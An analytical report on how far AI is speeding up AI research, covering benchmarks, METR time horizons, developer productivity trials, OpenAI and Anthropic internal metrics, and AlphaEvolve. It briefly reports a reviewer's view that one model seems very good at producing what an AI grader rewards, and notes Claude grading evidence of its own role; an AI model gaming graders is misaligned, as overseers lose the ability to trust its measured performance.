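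Individual benchmarks are a poor substitute, because a change in score doesn't show how much a model improved unless the benchmark's slope is known. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1. On the S-shaped curve above, with a slope of 0.2, this would be a gain of about 3 ECI points, or two and a half months of progress at the recent rate. With a slope of 0.1, it would be about 6 points, or five months.

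High benchmark scores may also overstate how useful a new model is. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will reward. If this one reviewer is right, higher scores would be weaker evidence than usual of a better research assistant.

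### Why METR's time horizons cannot settle the question

METR's figures seem to show progress accelerating. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

But these periods overlap. The models released since 2024 are also in the other two groups, where slower growth in earlier years lowers the average. The figures are good evidence that growth was faster after 2024 than before it, but they do not show whether growth sped up again between 2024 and 2026. Testing that would require comparing separate periods within those years, each with only a handful of models.

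The choice of tasks also affects the result. At roughly 5 ECI points per doubling, a gain of 14 points a year implies a doubling about every 130 days, much slower than METR's 89 days. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* notes that METR measures coding tasks, which laboratories focus on disproportionately. Time horizons may therefore have grown faster than general capability.

A bigger problem is that too few of the tasks are hard enough to measure the best models well. METR fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time each task takes a skilled person. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. This works best with many tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less. When a model succeeds at most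 of the long tasks, its estimated horizon depends heavily on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve.

The problem was already visible in late 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4.8 hours on the original tasks, with a confidence interval from 1.8 to 20.4 hours. The top of that interval is about three and a half doublings above the bottom. At one doubling every 89 days, the best models would take about ten months to improve that much, so the error on a single model could hide a large change in pace. Modelling choices also affect the estimates. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

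METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, announced about two months later, it gave only "at least 16 hours". METR warns on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. At one doubling every 89 days, the horizon would have grown by about two thirds of a doubling between the two models. METR's result is compatible with a true horizon of 16 hours, which would mean slower growth than that, and with one of 48 hours, which would mean two doublings in about two months.

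METR also measures some models late and skips others because of limited capacity. Hindustan Times reports that METR was among the outside groups that tested Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November, but such tests do not necessarily produce a time horizon. Even if they do, METR will need many more tasks that take people days or weeks before it can tell whether the doubling time has shortened.

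## Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds up developers

A model can score well on benchmarks without making its users much faster. To measure the labour speed-up directly, researchers have timed programmers with and without AI, asked them how much it helps, and counted what they produce.

### METR's randomised trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in open-source projects they already worked on. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

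The programmers first estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. On these tasks, they could still work without AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts were further off, with machine-learning researchers predicting a 38% cut and economists 39%. The programmers' mistake was specifically about AI, since they could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

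The trial measured how long each task took, and the programmers had defined each task before the coin flip. This avoids a common problem with counting lines of code or finished jobs. Those counts can rise without any more work getting done, because AI often makes code longer and can lead programmers to split one job into several.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and many had knowledge of unwritten conventions that the AI lacked. Becker and colleagues found some evidence that this familiarity, the size of the projects and the AI's unreliability all contributed to the slowdown, but the sample was too small to test each cause separately.

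The trial was a hard test for AI because it covered short tasks in large codebases that the programmers knew very well. Becker and colleagues say that people starting a new project or working in unfamiliar code could see a large speed-up. The tools are also long out of date, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of AI today. The programmers' misjudgement is more relevant to later evidence, because it shows that people can use AI for many hours and still be wrong about whether it saves them time.

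### The second trial and its missing tasks

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, both groups appeared to work faster with AI, though neither result rules out a small slowdown. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

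METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some stayed out of the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if programmers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take 2 hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to 12 minutes each and makes no difference to the other seven, so the total falls from 20 hours to 14.6, a saving of 27%. If the programmer withholds those three tasks from the trial, the measured saving is zero.

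The size of the bias is hard to estimate. Programmers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, but the first trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong. METR thinks the problem affected only a minority of programmers and tasks, and its cut in pay to $50 an hour may have caused part of the problem. Some participants ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, which made it unclear how many hours each task had taken.

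METR believes AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this mainly on conversations with participants. It says its own data are only very weak evidence of how much the speedup increased.

### Time saved on old work and the value of new work

Even an exact measurement of coding speed would not tell us how much more a person gets done. Take someone who spends 40% of their time coding, and suppose AI makes the coding three times faster. By Amdahl's law, they finish the same work

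$$\frac{1}{0.6 + 0.4/3} \approx 1.36$$

times faster. A 40-hour week of work now takes a little over 29 hours.

But most people would use the spare time to do more. Suppose this person keeps coding for 40% of the week. They now produce three times as much code and the same amount of everything else. Without AI, this much work would have taken 0.6 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 weeks. That does not make them 1.8 times as productive, because without AI they would not have chosen to write so much code.

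METR (2026) therefore separates the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks and the increase in value. If people divide their time sensibly, the increase in value lies between the two speed-ups. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) derives this ordering from a model of someone dividing a fixed amount of time among tasks. In the example, value rises by a factor of 3^0.4, or about 1.55, if it is proportional to code^0.4 × other work^0.6.

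| What one measures | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Speed-up on the old work | 1.36 |
| Increase in the value of a week's work | 1.55 |
| Speed-up on the new work | 1.8 |

The gap widens as AI makes some tasks very quick. In one of METR's examples, a programmer spends half the day on work that AI makes five times faster. The three speedup estimates are 1.67, 2.24 and 3. METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. For instance, a researcher might build an elaborate interactive dashboard for a dataset when a simple chart would have done nearly as well.

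The time that people save on tasks they hand to AI is weak evidence of their overall productivity. METR (2026) analysed how seven of its technical staff used the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that the tasks would have taken them between 1.5 and 13 times as long without it. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the true productivity gain. The staff had chosen to use AI on these tasks, and they might never have done some of them by hand.

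### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked them in three ways how much AI increased the value of their work. For example, it asked how long they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. When METR asked about speed instead, the median was 3 times.

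One would expect that pattern if people use AI partly for tasks of lower value. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The academic's speed-up on the week's work is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if the website hardly matters to the research. A survey that asks only about speed could therefore get a high figure even when people answer accurately. Anthropic's staff gave a median of about four times in its own survey, but METR suspects that such surveys lead people to answer in terms of speed.

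The value figures also have problems. To answer, people must imagine a month of work without AI, which many of them have not had for a long time. Two of the value questions should have produced roughly matching answers but did not. METR looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

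The survey's answers can't be corrected with any confidence using the 2025 trial. Programmers in that trial believed AI had made them about 1.25 times as fast, but they worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's range of 1.4 to 2 by this factor gives 0.9 to 1.3, anything from a slight loss to a modest gain. But the trial involved 16 people with older tools and measured time instead of value, and there is no good reason to think the error has stayed the same.

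The respondents may also be unrepresentative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because knowing about the earlier trial had made them more cautious, or because their work is different.

### From more code to more software

Records of actual output don't rely on developers' memories. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within a year. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that programmers have submitted for review and that have been added to the main code.

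The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among those with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this rise may not have been due to AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. This comparison gave a smaller estimated gain of 1.46 times.

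The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and more productive people may use it more. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. These methods may underestimate the gain, because they don't credit AI with any improvement that reached everyone at once, which could include the effect of better models.

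The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. This fits the METR trial, in which programmers worked on mature projects.

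The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but their measures could miss faults that take months to surface. They regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, since the company was keen on AI and put no limit on spending.

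After a code change is merged, more steps remain before a product is released. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub through several stages of production. It compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from one year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI without leaving a public trace. Developers using autocomplete tools made 40% more commits (saved sets of code changes). Adding agents that work alongside the developer raised the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents raised it to 180%. The table shows the combined effect of the tools at each stage.

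| Stage | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

These are averages of each developer's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. The first row therefore does not mean that total code rose seventeenfold.

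Demirer and colleagues explain the losses with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further work, such as review and design decisions. Extra code can replace very little of this work. They put the elasticity of substitution at 0.25, where a value of zero would mean that extra code is useless without a matching increase in the other work. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by $A$, and people do no more work at the next stage than before, the next stage's output rises by a factor of

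$$\left(\theta A^{-3} + 1 - \theta\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $\theta$ is the percentage by which that stage's output would rise if it received 1% more from the stage before. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.5. Twice as much code then raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and even an unlimited supply of code would do no better. The same kind of loss happens again at each later stage.

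Developers can use the time they save on writing code for reviewing, which the formula leaves out. Demirer and colleagues chose the elasticity to fit the falling numbers in the table, so it isn't independent proof that human work is the bottleneck. Wordier code or more frequent commits would also make the gains look larger in the early stages than in the late ones. The study traces effects for only about 30 weeks after adoption, so it may miss releases from long projects.

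App store data suggest that more of the gain is lost after release. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and changed little on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

### From software to frontier research

Researchers at a frontier laboratory face some of the same bottlenecks, but they also spend much of their time waiting for experiments. They can prepare other experiments in the meantime, but those also need chips. Counts of pull requests and releases do not measure this waiting, so either could rise much more than research speed does.

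METR's survey included 71 researchers, but METR warns that even accurate answers about personal value would be only a proxy for the speed of AI progress. The proxy could be too high, or it could be too low because it leaves out research that AI agents do on their own and any gains from reorganising a laboratory around them.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his personal view, has tried to estimate how much AI has raised each researcher's output. He starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the new code is as useful per line as the old, a standard economic model implies that each researcher's output rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa thinks the new code is less useful, so his central estimate is about 2.5.

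Kwa converts researcher output into research speed using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. In the formula, research speed grows as the 0.55 power of researcher output when compute stays the same, so a 2.8-fold gain in output per researcher speeds up research by a factor of 1.77. Doubling research speed would take a 3.5-fold gain.

These results depend heavily on how much of their time researchers used to spend coding, and Kwa's figure of one half is roughly the median guess among people he asked. If the true share was 30%, the same eightfold increase in code would multiply researcher output by 1.9 and research speed by 1.4. On the other hand, he assumes that AI helps only with coding. If it also made the rest of the job 1.3 times faster, his first estimate of the multiplier on researcher output would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

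## What OpenAI and Anthropic report about AI doing their research

Outsiders such as Kwa have to estimate research speed from the few figures that laboratories publish, while the laboratories can count every experiment, line of code and every hour that an AI agent runs. OpenAI and Anthropic both released figures of this kind in September 2026, and OpenAI released more in November.

Nearly all the published figures measure research inputs, such as staff, chips and the running time of agents, or activity, such as writing code or running experiments. Few measure results, meaning better training methods and more capable models. Inputs and activity can both grow without the next model arriving sooner or being better.

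### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had reached the intern goal. It defines the intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

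This definition does not include a success rate, so a system that completes one in ten such tasks could meet it. The longest tasks for which OpenAI highlighted success rates in November take four to eight hours, and agents completed 35% of those on their own. They presumably complete a smaller share of tasks that take several days, though the definition allows a person to help. OpenAI could also reach the goal without its research going any faster, because the goal is about what the system can do.

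### Agent hours and spending

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, equivalent to about one agent per person running day and night. Until June, total agent time had been lower than total human time. The count of people covers the whole research organisation, including managers and infrastructure engineers.

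Agent time is an input and a poor measure of how much work gets done. An agent that spends six hours on an approach that fails adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours fixing a serious bug. Researchers can also run several agents on the same problem and keep only the best answer. A better model might lower the total by finishing the same jobs sooner.

Spending on agents has the same weakness. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, in November, put the October figures at $2,400 and $23,000. These figures are based on the list prices that outside customers pay, so switching to a more expensive model would raise them even if the agents did no more work.

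Some of the growth looks dramatic because it started from a low base. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that agent output for the typical research employee rose 124-fold between December and August, but the median researcher had used agents only modestly at the start of the year. OpenAI also tracks how many researchers run four or more agents at once, including agents started by other agents. A researcher whose one agent splits a job among three helpers therefore counts as running four.

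Anthropic's comparable figure, also a measure of input, is about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*.

For its November report, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answers, to separate questions, were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. A team willing to lose 40% of its people to keep its agents expects six people with agents to do about as much as ten without, which would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then be about 1.3 times as fast. This is a rough estimate from a hypothetical question, but the speedup is far smaller than the growth in agent hours.

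It is also much lower than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal Slack polls in October, staff put the gain from the newest internal model at up to 12 times. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because staff answered with little effort. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

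### Code and experiments

Anthropic's best-known figures are about code. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as Claude worked for longer without help. This timing is good evidence that AI caused the increase.

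If output is eight times the old level and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times as much code as engineers used to produce in total. They are unlikely to be writing that much more by hand. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its method misses some of Claude's code, and that the remainder also includes code that other software generates automatically. Claude's true share is therefore probably higher than 80%, and part of the eightfold rise may be this automatically generated code.

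The amount of merged code measures activity, including work that has little to do with the next model. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes presumably helped customers, and they added to the count of merged code, but they may not have made the next model arrive any sooner.

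A company can also raise the count by checking code less carefully. Anthropic found that human review had become a bottleneck, as He and colleagues did at the software company they studied. When Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on old code changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which would help human reviewers but still leave most of those bugs for someone else to find. Anthropic's staff also now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

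Experiment counts measure research more directly than lines of code do. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. The increase coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly, which alone would allow more experiments. The count could also rise because researchers run smaller experiments, or test weaker ideas now that agents make tests easy to set up.

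OpenAI's security measures that summer showed that total computing power can be a poor measure of work on the next model. On 7 August, after finding signs that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the company restricted where staff could run it. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss.

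These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Anyone who looked only at the total would have missed a large cut in work on the company's next flagship. They would also have missed it by looking at experiments per experimenter, which reached a record high in August.

### How often agents finish a task

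A success rate is more informative than a count of hours or lines of code because it shows whether the agents' work achieved anything. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to review researchers' sessions with agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and look for evidence of how it turned out. OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

Between January and July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In November the company reported that, from March to October, the share of tasks agents finished on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

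Success rates varied even more between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved code for running and serving finished models.

The overall success rate therefore depends on which tasks researchers give to agents. If researchers assigned equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, agents would complete 52% of them. If researchers learned to assign three monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, the same agents would complete about 66%. If researchers trust a new model with harder tasks, its success rate may fall even though it is more capable. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed over the year.

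The pattern also matters for the length of the cycle. An agent that monitors a training run can save a researcher a night of checking charts and may catch a fault early, but it doesn't shorten a run that goes well. Building practice environments is one of the labour-intensive parts of post-training, and agents succeeded at only 29% of tasks involving environments for training and testing models. They can still be useful for this if failures are easy to spot, because a researcher can ask for a hundred environments and throw most of them away.

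One of OpenAI's more convincing signs of saved time is that researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of its main internal technical support channels. Attendance has also dropped at the sessions where some teams helped colleagues with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over these questions. Researchers who get an answer from an agent do not have to wait for a colleague, which could shorten the time between experiments, though OpenAI does not say by how much.

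### The 15-minute reading of OpenAI's chart

Ramez Naam drew a much less impressive conclusion from OpenAI's September chart of success rates. He read it as showing that agents' 80% time horizon stayed at roughly 15 minutes from January to July, meaning that they succeeded four times out of five only on tasks that would take a person about that long. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam later estimated 16 minutes from OpenAI's November data and about nine minutes from a similar Google chart.

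This and OpenAI's statement that success rates rose can both be true, although they seem to conflict. The 80% horizon depends mostly on how reliable agents are at short tasks, so success on long tasks can double while the horizon hardly moves. The table below uses the November figures for a rough check. It assumes that success follows an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer, as METR does when it calculates time horizons, and treats the two groups of tasks as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

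| Month | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 50 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

On these assumptions, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months. The 80% values are far outside the range of the data, so they could easily be wrong by a large factor. The October value matches Naam's partly by luck, since he adjusted his upwards for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. But the calculation suggests that his reading is plausible, and that the same data can show almost no growth or fast growth depending on the success rate used.

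Whether the 50% or the 80% horizon matters more depends on how hard the work is to check. If a researcher can quickly see whether an agent has succeeded, a 50% chance of saving half a day is worth taking. If a mistake could ruin an experiment without anyone noticing, even an 80% chance of success is too low, and someone has to check the work in detail.

Naam also compares OpenAI's figure with the horizon expected from benchmark scores, which is 33 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR bases task length on the time generally skilled programmers take, and experts in the particular field can be up to ten times as fast. If that accounted for a full factor of ten, a gap of about threefold would remain. Naam is right that agents do worse on messy real work than benchmarks suggest. But a nearly flat 80% horizon doesn't show that AI's contribution to research is flat, because researchers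 may be giving better agents harder work.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

On 17 September, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale that Epoch AI developed. At AL0, AI plays no part in a task. At AL3, it "collaborates", doing large parts of the task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, no person is involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that an AL5 system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and then develop, test and deploy the solution.

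In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, including the 26% at AL4. Anthropic found no area of work at AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic grouped the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

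So Claude both gathered and graded the evidence about its own role. Generous grading would not necessarily create a false trend, since Claude might have been just as generous about February. But a false trend could arise if agents now write more of the messages and documents, because Claude's part in the work would then be better documented than before.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures "the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up development". This goes too far, because the index measures how people and AI divide the work, not how fast the work gets done. The index would be 26% in each of the following three cases, though the speed-ups differ. Suppose the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude made that part ten times as fast while the rest stayed the same. The whole job would take 76.6% of the original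 time (74% + 2.6%), so it would go about 1.3 times as fast. If collaborating with Claude also made another 64% of the work 1.5 times as fast, the whole job would go about 1.8 times as fast. If supervising Claude took as long as doing the work by hand, there would be no speed-up.

The jump from under 1% to 26% could also exaggerate how much Claude's role changed. If many kinds of task were just below the AL4 cut-off in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all past it by August. The sample of tasks dates from July, so it can include what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which raise the share that Claude leads without reducing researchers' old workload.

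Even so, the index is more useful than a count of agents, because it covers the whole range of research work and can show which parts still depend on people. Anthropic plans to publish the figures regularly, and repeated readings would be more informative than the first, especially if outsiders checked the ratings.

### Judgement and new ideas

If agents do most of the routine work, progress may come to depend on how well someone chooses what to try. Anthropic tested Claude on this using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction, gave Claude models only the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's proposal or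 the researcher's actual choice was better.

Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The difference is about 17 moments out of 129, and a sample of that size gives each percentage a margin of error of eight or nine points.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had done badly, so the test does not show that Claude has better judgement than they do. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If one research decision in five resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, a model with these success rates would beat the researcher about 29% of the time.

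The result measures the quality of one input to research, the advice a researcher can get from Claude. It could rise without faster progress if researchers ignored the advice, or if newer models got better only at writing proposals that another Claude rates highly. But if researchers can recognise good suggestions, even advice that is usually worse than their own ideas could sometimes save them from spending a long time on unproductive approaches.

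Anthropic has also given agents a whole research project, on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% after a total of 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute.

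This is a research result, not just activity, and the agents designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale production models. An improvement has to work at that scale before it can help the next model.

At OpenAI, people still supply most of the important ideas. *Research acceleration* classifies agents' output by type of work, and high-level planning is only a tiny fraction of it. This is weak evidence on its own, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program, but staff accounts support the same conclusion. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI's specialists credited the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra mainly to people. Post-training and safety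 researchers credited people with all of these ideas. Pre-training researchers had worked out some solutions with Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

Anthropic argues that this may not hold back progress much. It says that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If so, AI could speed up research considerably before it has any great ideas. But each round requires another experiment, and Anthropic itself says that progress depends largely on how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly. The argument therefore implies that progress would depend less on human ideas and more on compute.

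### Neither company reports a shorter cycle

Both companies describe individual steps that have become faster, but none of these figures gives the length of a development cycle. For example, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's researchers can now test experimental tools in one day instead of several. How much time this takes off a whole cycle depends on whether other work was waiting for those tests.

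OpenAI reports that its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes some tests the company developed itself. Epoch AI estimates that the best models from all companies have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is small and may not be real. OpenAI notes that its models score higher on its own version than on the original, and if that advantage has grown over time, it would inflate the yearly gain.

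In its November report, OpenAI put agent time at 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5, an elevenfold increase. The rate of capability gain shows no comparable increase. Most of the extra agent time may go into low-value work, or into work that then has to wait for compute. It may also be too early to tell. Agents overtook people in total hours only in June, so much of their work may go into models that OpenAI has not yet released.

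The best evidence on Anthropic's results comes from an outside organization, METR, which examined the company's internal data from August to October. METR estimated that capability scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic could have achieved this faster gain with or without a shorter cycle between model generations.

METR's report also contains dates that bear on the cycle. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three unreleased models whose training runs finished in July, August–September and September–October. The runs finished a month or two apart, but without the starting dates, nobody can tell whether each model took two months or a year, since the projects may have overlapped and the models may share a base.

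Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to METR's report by writing, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." In the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promises the company's own analysis within weeks. He also defends Anthropic's redaction of much of METR's evidence, on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. A laboratory that had found a way to shorten its cycle would have the same reasons to withhold the evidence.

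## AI-written improvements to training code

Training code is one of the few areas where a laboratory can directly measure how much time AI saves, because it can time the old and new code on the same chips. The results range from a 1% cut in the time of a real training run to a 52-fold speed-up of a small test program. Most of the difference comes from how well people had already tuned the code and how much of the total running time the improved part takes up.

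### AlphaEvolve and the 1% saving

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs by trial and selection. A person gives it a description of the problem, a simple working program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate solution. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, a language model then changes parts of some of the best programs so far. AlphaEvolve compiles and scores the new versions, and adds only the best correct ones to its database for the next round. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the selection also preserves some variety, for instance in program length.

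The system can try a great many candidates because an evaluator scores them automatically, but someone has to write an evaluator that rewards the intended result. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

Google DeepMind (2025) used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small program that does one basic calculation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during the training of Gemini, the company's main family of models. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split the multiplication into smaller pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

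Amdahl's law explains why speeding up a kernel shortens the whole training run by a smaller percentage. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time. If that shortened the whole run by only 1%, the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of the training time. Even a kernel that took no time at all would have shortened training by only about 5%.

A 1% saving on a three-month training run is slightly less than a day, or about a quarter of a percent of the whole development cycle if that cycle takes a year. Halving the training time would take about 69 such savings, compounded.

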